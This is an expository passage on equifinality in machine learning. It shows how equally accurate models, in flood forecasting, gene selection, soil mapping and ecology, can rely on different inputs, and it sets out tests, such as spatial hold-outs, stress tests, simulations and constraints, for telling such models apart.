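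They measured permutation importance by shuffling each input 50 times on the test floods. On average across the eight datasets, the forests and linear models relied mainly on precipitation and catchment features, while the networks relied mainly on soil moisture. Yet the three algorithms predicted closely matching peaks.

The algorithms agreed on some patterns. Precipitation mattered more in the south, where steep slopes quickly turn rain into floods, than in the flatter north. Soil moisture mattered most in the same region for all three, but Schmidt and colleagues could not connect this to known hydrology. They concluded that equifinality also affects machine learning, and that the algorithms differed too much for a more detailed physical interpretation.

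The study supports that conclusion for different algorithms but not for different hyperparameters. Each forest had a single configuration. Schmidt and colleagues could have tested hyperparameters directly by comparing input importance among all the candidate networks within 1% of the best, but they interpreted only one network per dataset.

The three algorithms also did not always score equally well. The forests did best on most of the datasets, and the 1% tolerance applied only within each algorithm. Schmidt and colleagues selected the networks by their error on the test floods, so the networks' test scores are somewhat optimistic and the true gap to the forests may be wider. Only the forests and linear models had inputs removed. A network with 40 overlapping inputs may spread its reliance differently from a forest with fewer inputs, even if both have learned much the same thing about floods.

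Schmidt and colleagues recommend training several algorithms, applying more than one explanation method, and recalculating each input's importance in every cross-validation fold to see how much it varies.

### Later studies of rivers and lakes

In *Equifinality in River Discharge Prediction Revealed Through Explainable AI*, Chen, Mudd and Moulds (2025) compared only long short-term memory networks, which process a record day by day, trained on river basins in the United Kingdom. The networks reached comparable accuracy with different combinations of correlated inputs describing landforms, land cover, soil and climate. This is closer to equifinality in the strict sense, but the short conference abstract gives no scores, so a reader cannot judge how similar the networks' accuracy was.

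*On Robustness of the Explanatory Power of Machine Learning Models* (Panigrahi, Razavi and colleagues, 2024) explicitly includes hyperparameters in its study of water quality in an experimental pit lake. Small changes to a model's design could completely alter which inputs its predictions depended on, while different families of model had similar predictive power. The abstract doesn't show how much hyperparameters contributed, because it groups them with the random seed, the kind of model and the data split.

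In *Interpretable feature incorporation machine-learning framework for flood magnitude estimation*, Ford, Brunner and colleagues (2026) used only random forests to estimate the size of 6,934 winter floods in 134 near-natural UK catchments. They added inputs in groups and recorded how the forest changed. The test R² was 0.66 with latitude and longitude alone and 0.84 with every group included. It was still 0.83 after they removed location, weather patterns and the most redundant of the remaining inputs.

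In this reduced forest, SHAP ranked the catchment's aridity first, ahead of rainfall on the day of the flood. Ford and colleagues suggest that aridity captures broad geographic gradients that latitude and longitude may have represented in the simpler forests. An analyst who saw only the simplest forest would attribute to location an effect that SHAP attributes to climate in the reduced forest.

The rankings also differed between regions, but this is weaker evidence of equifinality because the regional forests fitted different floods with partly different inputs, and rivers on chalk respond differently from rivers on steep hills. Ford and colleagues also checked that 2,000 trees gave almost the same accuracy as 1,000. They concluded that their results did not depend on the hyperparameters, but the check shows this only for accuracy, not for the SHAP rankings.

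Ford later described the problem more directly in *What machine learning can and cannot tell us about floods*, a post on the European Geosciences Union blog. Ford recalls that the most important inputs could change with the model's setup, the other inputs, the spatial scale or the explanation method, and therefore treats importance as evidence about a model under one particular setup.

### The range of importance across tied models

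Fisher and colleagues proposed reporting how far an input's importance varies across the whole Rashomon set. They call this range model class reliance:

MCR_j = [ min MR_j(f), max MR_j(f) ], for f in the Rashomon set

Here MR_j(f) is model f's reliance on input j, where 1 means no reliance.

In an invented example, rainfall and soil moisture each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Flow equals 0.5 × rainfall + 0.5 × soil moisture, plus noise with a variance of 1, so the lowest possible mean squared error is 1.00. The models are weighted sums of the two inputs. The last column of the table shows the result of shuffling the two inputs together, so that each day's rainfall stays paired with that day's soil moisture.

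| Weight on rainfall | Weight on soil moisture | Error | Reliance on rainfall | Reliance on soil moisture | Reliance on the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.05 | 2.81 | 1.00 | 2.81 |
| 0.72 | 0.28 | 1.01 | 2.00 | 1.17 | 2.88 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 2.90 |
| 0.28 | 0.72 | 1.01 | 1.17 | 2.00 | 2.88 |
| 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 2.81 | 2.81 |

With a tolerance of 0.05, model class reliance for rainfall runs from about 1.0 to 2.8. Some tied models do not use rainfall at all, so the data do not show that a good model needs it. With a tolerance of 0.01, the range narrows to about 1.2 to 2.0, and every tied model uses rainfall. An upper end close to 1 would mean that no good model relies on the input.

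Separate ranges for the two inputs don't show that models with high reliance on one have low reliance on the other. *Variable Importance Clouds* represents each model's reliances as a single point, so the analyst can see which combinations occur. A simpler option is to shuffle the two inputs as a pair. In the example, every model's reliance on the pair is between 2.8 and 2.9, so the models rely about equally on wet conditions and differ only in how that reliance is divided between rain and soil.

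The calculation is exact for only a few kinds of model. Fisher and colleagues give procedures for linear regression and some kernel methods. For sparse decision trees, Xin and colleagues calculate an input's importance in every tree their algorithm lists, then take the minimum and maximum. A modeller with a few hundred tied boosted models can do the same, but the true range may be wider, as with ambiguity. Ewald and colleagues compared sparse trees with a mixed set of models and found that the result also depends on the kinds of model in the collection.

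*The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) objects that a range of importance values shows which values are possible but doesn't estimate how important the input is. One unusual model can widen an otherwise narrow range. The paper also shows that existing importance measures for Rashomon sets are unstable when the data change slightly. Its method estimates how importance is distributed across the tied models and resampled versions of the data.

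A modeller may not need thousands of models to get a useful ranking of inputs. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* ranked inputs by how much the objective worsened when each one was left out, and compared the ranking from the best tree with that from at least 10,000 near-best trees. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated, reached 0.7 on only five datasets. When the best 100 trees were used instead of the best one, it reached 0.7 on 17 datasets. On the anneal dataset, τ rose from 0.02 to 0.59.

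### How a tuning grid can choose the genes

The most detailed evidence that a hyperparameter can change an explanation comes from linear models. In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2026) trained logistic regressions to distinguish tumours from normal tissue using the activity of 1,000 genes. The only hyperparameter was the strength of a penalty on large coefficients. Bensmail fitted 10,000 models, one for each combination of 100 penalty strengths and 100 train–test splits, so all models within a split were trained and tested on the same patients.

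Mean accuracy was 98.4%, and the strongly and weakly penalized models differed by 0.21 percentage points. They gave the same label to 99% of cases but ranked different genes highest. The gene HMGCS2 was among the top 50 for the strongly penalized models in 73 of the 100 splits and for the weakly penalized ones in none. For CCK, the counts were 2 and 87. The rankings changed gradually with the penalty, and much of the change fell within the range of penalties that standard software searches by default.

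Whether these models are tied depends on the tolerance. Bensmail uses one percentage point, which is generous when the models are wrong on only 1.6% of cases. The two ends of the transition differ by 0.21 points, about an eighth of that error rate, so they would not be tied under a tolerance of 5% of the error rate. The strongly penalized models were also more accurate in 96 of the 100 splits. Near the middle of the transition, the gap fell to 0.055 points, which is within the 5% tolerance.

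Bensmail then simulated a common practice in genomics: averaging the explanations from a whole tuning grid and reporting the top 50 genes. The explanations came from LIME, which fits a simple model to the predictions for slightly altered copies of a case. Each simulated researcher drew ten splits and used a grid of ten penalties. Eleven genes were typical only of the strongest penalties and four only of the weakest. The table uses C, the inverse of the penalty's strength, so a low C means a strong penalty.

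| Centre of the grid (C) | C of the fitted model most like the averaged panel | Strong-penalty genes recovered | Weak-penalty genes recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0015 | 86% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.0071 | 43% | 59% |
| 0.32 | 0.022 | 27% | 87% |
| 1 | 0.033 | 19% | 100% |
| 10 | 3.3 | 16% | 100% |

Across 350 simulated researchers, the rank correlation between the grid's centre and the C of the closest model was 0.92. The choice of grid could affect laboratory work. Excluding genes common to all the models, a researcher with a grid centred at 0.01 and one with a grid centred at 10 would have shared only 2.4 of their ten leading candidates on average, although the grids' mean accuracies differed by 0.06 points.

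Averaging also created combinations that no single model supported. With a grid from 0.01 to 10, the averaged panel shared 41 of its 50 genes with the closest fitted model. For 43 of 50 researchers, however, the panel combined the genes of strongly and weakly penalized models more fully than any model they had averaged. HMGCS2 appeared in none of the 50 panels. Keeping only genes that ranked in the top 50 of at least 70% of the models didn't solve the problem. The resulting 24 genes all appeared together in one fitted model's top 50, but they included none of the 11 strong-penalty genes.

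Averaging did worse when Bensmail reconstructed Lewis and Kemp's published analysis of radiation resistance and refitted it on 20 resamples of the patients. On average, two refits shared about nine of their top 50 genes. The refit closest to the averaged panel contained only 23 of the panel's 50 genes, and no gene in the panel appeared in all 20 refits.

Boosted trees, by contrast, gave nearly the same explanations when only their seed differed. On the tumour data, Bensmail trained 100 boosted models per split, with each tree fitted to a random 80% of the cases and genes. The average similarity between their SHAP explanations was 0.98 and no pair fell below 0.89, on a scale where 1 means that two explanations point in exactly the same direction. The boosted models also favoured most of the genes typical of strongly penalized regressions, so models can favour those genes without that penalty.

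This shows that equally good models sometimes rely on the same inputs. Boosted trees might still rely on different inputs under other settings, because Bensmail did not vary their depth, learning rate or any other hyperparameter. The cause of the variation in the regressions is also uncertain. The variation disappeared when Bensmail replaced the genes with uncorrelated combinations of them, as one would expect if interchangeable inputs were responsible, but that step also discarded much of the information in the data.

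### Settings that suit prediction but bias effects

Real data cannot show which of two tied models has the right weights, but simulated data can. Pichler and Hartig (2023), in *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?*, generated data with known effects and measured what each model had learned. They used the average conditional effect, which is the slope of the model's prediction with respect to one input, averaged over the n cases:

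ACE_k = (1/n) Σ_i ∂f(x_i)/∂x_k

For a linear model, this is the coefficient. For other models, it estimates how much the prediction changes when the input rises by one unit.

In one simulation, two inputs had a correlation of 0.9, but only one affected the outcome. The random forest assigned more of the effect to the inactive input than any other method did, probably because each split considers a random subset of inputs that sometimes leaves out the active one. Boosted trees and penalized linear regression did this less. A neural network without a penalty was almost unbiased, but adding dropout gave it a bias similar to the forest's.

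Pichler and Hartig expected boosting to favour the stronger of two correlated inputs. They found that boosting with linear models does so at first, but later rounds correct it. Stopping early can therefore leave the model relying too much on one input, as in the earlier example of rainfall and soil moisture.

They then tested 1,000 configurations of each method on small datasets with 100 inputs, recording the error in the predictions and in the estimate of one known effect. For boosted trees, higher learning rates and more trees reduced the bias in that estimate. For forests, considering more inputs at each split and using larger leaves did the same. The best settings for prediction differed from the best settings for estimating the effect, partly because the number of inputs considered at each split influenced the two errors differently. Models tuned for the effect estimated it more accurately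 on average.

Practitioners cannot copy this procedure directly, since tuning for an effect requires knowing its true size. They could run it on simulated data that resemble their own and avoid settings that badly distort the known effects. Choosing which inputs to include may matter more. Pichler and Hartig found that the harm from tuning for prediction was small compared with the benefit of selecting inputs according to a causal diagram.

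One example uses simulated data on lung cancer, smoking, diet and lung volume. In its causal diagram, lung volume is a collider, meaning that two other variables both affect it, and including it biases the estimated effect of smoking. Models that used all three inputs predicted better on data like the training data, but models that used only smoking and diet predicted better in a simulated randomized trial, where lung volume no longer varied with the treatment.

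### Comparing response curves

Two models can rely on an input equally but use it in opposite ways. Permutation importance doesn't detect this, because it measures how much shuffling the input worsens the model's score, not the direction of the input's effect. A partial dependence curve shows the direction. To draw one for rainfall, the modeller sets rainfall to 10 millimetres on every day in the data, leaves the other inputs unchanged, and averages the predictions. Repeating this at 20, 30 and 40 millimetres gives the rest of the curve.

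*Performance is not enough* (2023) compares a linear model, a decision tree, a forest and a neural network that all have a test R² of 0.729 and the same typical error. Their curves for the three inputs clearly differ, and the confidence bands barely overlap. The researchers constructed the data to produce this result, so it shows that equally accurate models can have different curves, but not how often they do.

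With hundreds of tied models, no one can inspect every curve. *Exploration of the Rashomon Set Assists Trustworthy Explanations for Medical Data* (Kobylińska, Krzyziński and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for selecting the few models whose curves differ most, and applies it to models that predict survival in a rare inflammatory disease. The method measures the difference between two curves with the Profile Disparity Index, the share of the input's range where the curves' slopes have different signs. If one model's predicted flow rises as rainfall increases from 0 to 100 millimetres, and another's rises until rainfall reaches 60 millimetres and then falls, the index is 0.4.

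The selection starts with the best-scoring model. At each step, the algorithm adds the tied model whose curves differ most, on average, from those of the models already selected. Suppose A is the best model, and the index averaged over all inputs is 0.10 between A and B, 0.35 between A and C, and 0.30 between A and D. The algorithm adds C. If C differs from B by 0.40 and from D by only 0.05, the averages become 0.25 for B and 0.175 for D, so the algorithm next adds B rather than D, whose curves are close to C's.

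The index ignores the size of a slope, so a negligible dip counts as much as a steep fall. This is a particular problem for tree ensembles, whose stepped curves have many flat stretches and small reversals. A modeller can smooth the curves first, or use the ordinary distance between curves, which Kobylińska and colleagues also offer. *Beyond the Single-Best Model* (2025) applies partial dependence to the near-best regression models from an automated search.

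Partial dependence also works less well when inputs are correlated. Setting rainfall to 100 millimetres on every day creates days with very heavy rain on dry soil, a combination the record may not contain. The curve then partly reflects how each model extrapolates. Kobylińska and colleagues note that accumulated local effects, an alternative curve, take the correlation into account. Comparing the two kinds of curve helps the modeller see whether the models disagree within the observed conditions or only beyond them.

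### Separating model differences from unstable explanations

Many explanation methods use random samples, so running one twice on the same model can give different explanations. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured this variation separately from the differences between models. They trained up to 100 neural networks per dataset that differed only in their starting weights, and explained each case ten times with the same network and method.

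On a dataset of dry beans, the average distance between repeated LIME explanations was 0.156 with 25 samples and 0.052 with 125. Some networks needed far more samples than others before their explanations became stable, and the default sample counts in a widely used library were too low for many of them. A modeller who accepted those defaults could mistake sampling noise for a difference between models.

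Müller and colleagues then used enough samples to make the explanations stable and compared different networks. The networks' predictions were almost indistinguishable, but many pairs still had very different explanations. Comparing the lists of the most important inputs often gave a different result from comparing the numerical contributions, so the measure should match how the explanations will be used. For example, a researcher who plans to follow up on ten genes should compare top-ten lists.

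Models can also appear to disagree because the modeller explained different cases for each one. Bensmail checked this in the radiation study, where each refit had its own test patients. Explaining one refit on two separate groups of 40 patients gave top-50 lists with an overlap of 0.89, where 1 means identical lists. Explaining two refits on the same 40 patients gave an overlap of 0.11, so the disagreement came from the models.

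Sometimes explanations disagree because of the quantity being explained. Bensmail also trained neural networks on the tumour data, and a few had SHAP explanations that pointed in the opposite direction from the rest. The explanations were for the raw score of one class. Adding the same amount to the raw scores of both classes changes that explanation but not the predicted probabilities, so the reversal does not prove that those networks classified patients differently.

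The engineer with two river models can use the same kind of comparison. One model's reliance on rainfall is 2.5 and the other's is 1.4. The engineer shuffles rainfall 50 times for each model, using the same test days and shuffled orders for both. If the result for either model typically varies by 0.05 between shuffles, the gap of 1.1 is far too large to be noise from the shuffling.

The engineer then retrains each configuration with several seeds. If one configuration's reliance on rainfall ranges from 1.3 to 2.6 across seeds, the engineer can conclude little about the hyperparameters from the original gap, although the models do differ. If each configuration stays close to its original value, the hyperparameters probably account for the gap. The engineer can then group models with similar reliances and similar curves, as in the diversity check on predictions. Two models that were grouped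 together by their predictions but are separated by their inputs deserve particular attention, because their agreement may hold only while rain and soil moisture continue to vary together.

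## What a good test score supports, and which tests add to it

A good test score from boosted trees is strong evidence that the model is correct only if a wrong model would rarely have scored as well.

A likelihood ratio compares two explanations by dividing the chance of some evidence under one by its chance under the other. The river model that relies mostly on rainfall misses by 12 cubic metres per second on average. If rainfall drives the river's floods, such a model might have an 80% chance of an error that low. If soil moisture drives them, the chance might still be 75%, because heavy rain and wet soil usually occurred together in the record. The ratio is 80/75, or about 1.07, so an engineer who started at even odds would now give rainfall about a 52% chance. The soil-moisture model's equally good score is equally weak evidence for soil moisture.

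A poor score is more informative. Suppose a third model, which relies mostly on the time of year, misses by 25. If a model with the right relations would do that badly only 1% of the time and a model with the wrong ones half the time, the likelihood ratio is 1/50, and a 50% chance that the model has the right relations drops to about 2%. Test scores can therefore rule out bad models even when they can't distinguish among the tied ones.

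A good test score directly supports only the first of the three meanings of "correct", that the model accurately predicts cases like those in the test. It is weaker evidence that the model will predict well under changed conditions, and the weakest evidence that it has captured the causes, since a model using any good proxy for them would get the same score.

### When prediction is all that matters

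Many users are not interested in causes. A forecaster deciding whether to issue a flood warning for tomorrow needs an accurate prediction, and either river model provides one on most days. This is a good argument as long as the new cases resemble the test cases.

*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that when the mix of inputs shifts slightly, models that were nearly the best remain nearly the best, within a slightly wider tolerance. All of them may still get worse if the new cases are harder. For classifiers, arithmetic gives a similar limit. Suppose two classifiers' error rates are one percentage point apart, and 2% of the cases are replaced by cases of a completely new kind. Even if one classifier gets every new case right and the other gets every one wrong, the gap grows only to 0.98 × 1 + 2, or about three points.

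Errors in predicted flow have no such limit. If storms on dry soil come to make up 2% of days, and the two river models' predictions differ by 80 cubic metres per second on each of those days, the gap between their average errors can grow by 0.02 × 80, or 1.6. That is large compared with an error of 12, and all of it comes from days when a warning may be needed.

The test must also use the outcome the user cares about. *Historical hydrometric context and explainable multi-horizon evaluation of a GloFAS-derived discharge product* describes a surrogate for river flow near Babahoyo in Ecuador. Its target was the output of GloFAS, a global flood forecasting system, not readings from a local gauge. The surrogate can score well on short forecasts because flow changes slowly and follows the seasons, but the score measures agreement with GloFAS, and the real river may behave differently.

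### From consistent accuracy to the importance of inputs

In *Achieving long-term success in irrigation commons*, Frey and Pokharel (2026) use test scores to draw a conclusion about inputs. They studied 218 community irrigation systems in Nepal that Elinor Ostrom's team first recorded decades ago and Pokharel surveyed again in 2013. They trained decision trees, random forests, boosted trees, linear models and support vector machines, each with default and tuned settings, to predict seven measures of irrigation performance, including whether enough water reached the far end of the canal.

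Median accuracy was about 0.65 for nearly all the algorithms. Frey and Pokharel take this consistency to indicate that "a large number of models accurately estimate the importance of contributing factors".

They support their case with more than the scores. They knew that forests and boosted trees can rank the same inputs differently, so they compared several algorithms and averaged the importances. They used only inputs that theory or earlier studies had linked to success, which reduces the risk of finding spurious links. They also state that they do not try to identify causal effects.

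Even so, equally accurate models can rely on different inputs, as in the German flood study. Similarly, in the irrigation results, system size dominated the importance ranking when Frey and Pokharel included it, but their models of performance were about as good without it. They say they remain unsure about the role of size.

The best models were also often only a few percentage points more accurate than a baseline that always predicts the most common outcome, so their accuracy leaves little to explain. A test set with 10% of the data has about 22 systems, so an accuracy of 65% on one such set has a standard error of about ten points. Algorithms could easily look consistent on so few cases. Only the three tree-based algorithms supplied importances, and they all learned from the same systems, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

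Comparing the importances model by model would be a more direct check. If they agreed, the ranking would at least be stable, but it could still mislead someone who wanted to improve a canal. Outside assistance, for example, ranked among the top inputs for several outcomes, possibly because agencies chose to help systems that were already likely to last. Frey and Pokharel suggest that their findings could help in designing future systems, but using them that way requires a causal interpretation, which they disclaim.

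### Portraits and paintings as inputs

Experiments with meaningless inputs show that a good score can reveal little about causes. In *A note on knowledge discovery and machine learning in digital soil mapping*, Wadoux, Samuel-Rosa and colleagues (2019) trained a random forest to predict the organic carbon in topsoil from photographs of people. They took the carbon values from part of an existing soil map and stretched 41 portraits over it, so that the inputs at each point were the shades of the portraits there.

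The random forest was trained on 500 random points, and its most important input was a portrait of the soil scientist Alex McBratney. On 1,000 other points, its predictions had a concordance of 0.67 with the map, where 1 means perfect agreement, and a typical error of 19.77 grams of carbon per kilogram of soil. Wadoux and colleagues consider this similar to the accuracy of existing soil maps.

The carbon values came from a map made by machine learning, so they were probably smoother and easier to predict than measurements from soil samples. Wadoux and colleagues also did not train a second forest on real environmental inputs for the same points, so they could not show directly that the two kinds of input give equal scores.

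Fourcade, Besnard and Secondi (2018), in *Paintings predict the distribution of species*, made that comparison for 509 European species. For each species, they built one model from paintings projected onto the map and another from climate and terrain. Most of the painting models rated "good" on the usual scores, and some beat the models with real inputs. Yanco, McDevitt and colleagues (2020), in *A modern method of multiple working hypotheses to improve inference in ecology*, reproduce one example, a land snail for which 20 paintings outscored 20 real variables under a random split of the data.

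The paintings work because they reveal location. Neighbouring places tend to have similar soil and species, and they also tend to have similar shades in a picture. With enough pictures, the combination of shades indicates where a point is, and the forest can predict a new point from training points nearby. Real inputs can also reveal location. *Random forest as a generic framework for predictive modeling* points out that enough environmental variables give every point on the globe a unique signature. A climate variable may therefore rank high partly because it helps identify where a point is.

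Behrens and Viscarra Rossel (2020), in *On the interpretability of predictors in spatial data science*, tested this explanation with computer-generated random patterns. They used soil data from three sites, in the Netherlands, Germany and Brazil, with 155 to 342 samples each. For each test, they gave a random forest 100 patterns that had no connection to the soil, varying the distance over which the patterns changed. Patterns that changed over very short distances predicted poorly. The cross-validated R² rose with the distance and reached its maximum when the patterns varied on about the same scale as the soil property. They chose the held-out points at random, so most of these points probably had training points nearby.

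These forests are correct only in that they fill gaps in a map that has already been sampled, and their variable importances explain nothing about soil. Wadoux and colleagues recommend treating importances as hypotheses for later experiments. Zhang and Wadoux (2026), in *Can Digital Soil Mapping Be Causal?*, add that interpreting importances involves a causal assumption, which soil mappers rarely state and even more rarely justify.

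### Holding out whole regions and periods

A random forest that uses its inputs to identify a point's location should do badly where it has no training points nearby. To test this, the modeller divides the map into blocks and holds out all the points in a block together. *A Tale of Two “Forests”* did this for a map of forest carbon, using square cells 50 kilometres wide. The random forest learned from 36 cells and predicted another 36 from which it had no data. For a river record, the blocks would be whole years or decades.

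Fourcade and colleagues found that such splits were, on average, better at separating the painting models from the real ones. They recommend judging species models only by how well the models transfer to distant areas, though they still advise caution with the scores. In *Mapping the density of giant trees in the Amazon*, a random forest's typical error rose from 4.8 trees per square kilometre in ordinary cross-validation to 10.5 in spatial cross-validation. Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) also report that spatial tests expose weak predictions, in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*.

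Scoring all the models on the same held-out blocks can separate those that tie under a random split, as the held-out temperatures did in the bitumen study. With only ten regions, though, a model's lead may come from a single region. The blocks should also match the intended use. If the model only has to fill gaps between dense samples, a test on distant regions will underestimate its accuracy for that task.

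A held-out period helps only if it contains the kind of change that matters. Boardman, Boisramé and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *Improving Model Calibrations in a Changing World*, using a process-based simulator of a California river basin where a fire in 2020 burned 56% of the forested area. They kept 30 parameter sets that reproduced the flow from 2015 to 2024 well. All 30 also did well on the previous decade, which had been held out. Yet their estimates of the increase in flow due to the fire ranged from 2% to 17%.

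Before the fire, vegetation accounted for 95% of the water the basin lost to the air in some simulations and only 77% in others, depending on the parameter set. Losing the trees therefore freed more water in some simulations than in others. The earlier decade had no comparable fire, so its data could not reveal this difference.

Boardman and colleagues then compared each set's average error before and after the fire. A set that overstates the fire's effect should begin to predict too much flow once the trees are gone. The error stayed nearly constant in eight of the 30 sets. They used the relation between the change in error and the predicted effect to estimate that a simulation with no change in error would predict an 11% increase in flow, with a 90% interval of 10% to 12%. The parameter set with the highest Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency predicted an increase 79% smaller than that estimate.

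No one can observe the same basin without the fire, so 11% is an inference. It assumes that the shift in error came from the way each set represented the fire and not, for instance, from four years of unusual weather. A second calibration using only pre-fire data gave a similar range, 9% to 12%, but that estimate relied on the same simulator and the same post-fire flows.

### Testing where tied models disagree

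Modellers can run stress tests without waiting for a fire or a new region. D'Amour and colleagues describe several designs, such as comparing scores across subgroups, scoring the model on a deliberately shifted dataset, and altering individual cases to see how the predictions change.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image-recognition networks that differed only in their random seed. Accuracy on ordinary images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict which networks would score higher on pixelated images, and neither did accuracy on other kinds of damaged image, so passing one stress test is poor evidence that a model will pass a different one.

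D'Amour and colleagues also ran an experiment on linear models that is closer to the problem of correlated inputs. Genetic variants often come in clusters whose members carry nearly the same information. The researchers built 1,000 models of eye pressure, each using a different set of variants to represent the clusters. The models did about equally well on British test subjects, but their accuracy varied much more on a non-British group. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.135.

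Later research has extended that 2020 work to other kinds of model. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) examined five policies (rules for choosing an agent's next action). They behaved identically when the agent had five jobs to complete, but their success rates diverged when it had six to ten.

For the two river models, a single well-chosen storm can be worth more than years of ordinary days. They predict 150 and 70 cubic metres per second for a storm on dry soil. Suppose the gauge records 140, and flows scatter around a correct prediction in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 40. The likelihood ratio in favour of the rainfall-based model is

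exp{ [(140 − 70)² − (140 − 150)²] / (2 × 40²) } = exp(1.5) ≈ 4.5

Three such storms with independent errors would raise it to about 90. The engineer would then have good reason to prefer the rainfall-based model for these storms, although an untried model might do better than both.

The predictions from the diversity check show which cases to look for. If the record contains none, the engineer can search the records of similar rivers or wait for the next such storm. They should also keep some of these cases out of model selection, because if they choose the model with the best stress-test score, that score will be partly luck too.

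Some checks need no observed outcomes. The engineer can add 10 millimetres of rain to every day, leave the other inputs alone, and count how often the predicted flow falls. If more rain should never lower the flow, a monotone constraint can enforce that during training.

### Trees beyond their training range

Tree ensembles need tests on extreme cases because their predictions stop changing beyond the range of the training data. In an invented example, flow is always twice the rainfall, and the record runs from 0 to 100 millimetres. A tree's last leaf covers days with more than 90 millimetres. Those days average 95, so the leaf predicts a flow of 190. A day with 150 millimetres falls in the same leaf, so the tree also predicts 190, although the true flow is 300.

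A random forest averages leaves like this one, so it can never predict more than the highest flow in its training data, which is 200. Boosted trees add up their leaf values and may go slightly higher, but each tree is flat beyond its last split, so their sum is too. Changing the depth or learning rate moves the plateau only a little. Several tied models might predict between 186 and 198, which would pass for close agreement in a diversity check even though every prediction is more than 100 too low.

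A straight line fitted to the same record would predict 300, but only because the example assumes a linear relation. If the river spilled over its banks at high flow, the line could be badly wrong too.

The modeller can expose the problem by holding out every day with more than 80 millimetres of rain. If the last leaf then covers 70 to 80 millimetres, the tree predicts a flow of about 150 for all the held-out days, whose true flows average about 180. Counting the future cases that fall outside the training range of each input also helps, but it misses new combinations, such as a storm on dry soil when the record contains both heavy rain and dry soil but never together.

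*Ecological niche model transferability of the white star apple* mapped where an African rainforest tree could grow. Boosted trees and random forests covered most of the known sites, but they also marked parts of southern and northern Africa that are unrealistic for the species. Three regression methods, which can continue a trend beyond the data, produced mostly unrealistic maps. Extrapolation may have contributed to these errors.

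### Simulated data with a known answer

Researchers can test a model on data whose true relations they set themselves, as Pichler and Hartig did. *Do pseudo-absence selection strategies influence species distribution models and their predictions?* does this with an invented species whose distribution depends only on climate.

D'Amour and colleagues applied the same idea to a process-based model of an epidemic. They generated infections from known values of the transmission rate β and the duration of infection D, then tried to recover both from the early counts. Early infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so the counts determine only that difference. For example, β = 0.3 per day with D = 10 days and β = 0.5 per day with D = 3.33 days both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. But at the peak, about 30% of the population is infected in the first case and about 9% in the second. The fitted forecast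 depended on the starting guess for D. A closer fit to the early counts would not resolve the ambiguity, but a separate study of how long patients stay infectious would help.

An engineer can run a similar experiment with a tree ensemble. They keep the river's real inputs, simulate flow using a rule in which only rainfall matters, add noise, and train the chosen configuration on the simulated data. They repeat this many times, then do the same with a rule in which only soil moisture matters. Suppose the model relies mostly on rainfall in 95 of 100 runs under the rainfall rule and in 10 of 100 under the soil moisture rule. If the model trained on the real data also relies mostly on rainfall, that result favours the rainfall rule with a likelihood ratio of 9.5. If the counts are 95 and 90, the ratio is about 1.06, and the model's importances provide almost no evidence about which rule is true.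 Either ratio applies to the real river only if one of the invented rules resembles how the river behaves.

Simulation can also show which measurements to collect. Yanco and colleagues simulated animals settling in a patchy landscape. In one version the animals preferred a certain habitat, and in another they preferred to be near each other. Both versions often produced the same share of animals in each habitat, so researchers could not identify the cause from that share. The animals that preferred to be near each other formed much tighter clusters, which suggests that a field team should also record where the animals settle.

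A modeller can check a surrogate on almost any input by running the original simulator. The most useful inputs to run are those on which surrogates with tied test scores disagree most, because the results show which surrogate matches the simulator. Testing the simulator itself still requires observations.

### Changing an input on purpose

An experiment can test interventions that are missing from the river's record. Suppose a planner drains the fields in one small catchment and leaves a similar neighbour alone. The rainfall-based model predicts that flood peaks in the drained catchment will fall by 5%, while the soil-moisture model predicts 30%. If the peaks fall by 27% relative to the neighbour, the result strongly favours the second model's account of soil moisture.

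Drains change soil moisture, but they also carry water to the river faster, so the comparison may not isolate the effect of soil moisture. The result covers only one relationship in one place, and the same model could still be wrong about snowmelt.

Yanco and colleagues suggest comparable experiments for their animals, such as placing decoys to see whether others settle nearby, or altering the habitat. An agency that could fund only half of the Nepalese canal systems could choose which ones by lottery. A later difference in performance between the funded and unfunded systems would be much better evidence for the value of assistance than the rank of assistance in an importance table.

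### When every model fails

Most of these tests only rank models, but limits of acceptability can rule out all of them. In *Towards a methodology for testing models as hypotheses in the inexact sciences*, Beven (2019) sets these limits by comparing the water that fell in each storm with the water that flowed out.

Rainfall and runoff measurements are often inconsistent. If gauges recorded 30 millimetres of rain and 36 millimetres of runoff from it, no model that conserves water could reproduce both figures. Acceptance limits that ignored this measurement error would reject good models.

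Gupta, Hantush and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of hydrological models at gauged and ungauged basins*, derived their limits from a quantile random forest, which predicts a range of flows instead of an average. They used these limits to judge one million parameter sets of a process-based model of the St. Joseph River watershed. The limits were wide, and many sets passed. The researchers then also tested the sets against five properties of the flow record, including the share of rainfall that becomes streamflow and the share of flow from slow underground sources, and in the end rejected every set as unfit for purpose.

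The rejection does not show whether the fault lies in the model's equations, the rainfall data or limits that were too strict.

The engineer can apply the same kind of standard to boosted trees before looking for ties, such as requiring predicted flood peaks to be within 20% of the gauge reading and annual flow within 5%. If every configuration meets the annual limit and none meets the peak limit, the engineer can use the models for water budgets, but flood warnings will need better inputs or a different kind of model.

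## Using constraints to rule models out

A stress test can separate models with similar test scores only if someone has data on unusual cases, whereas a constraint relies on something the modeller already knows, for instance that more rain should never lower a river's flow. The modeller rejects any model that breaks this rule, however well it scored.

### How a monotone constraint works inside boosted trees

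An increasing constraint on rainfall requires

f(r, s) ≤ f(r′, s) whenever r ≤ r′

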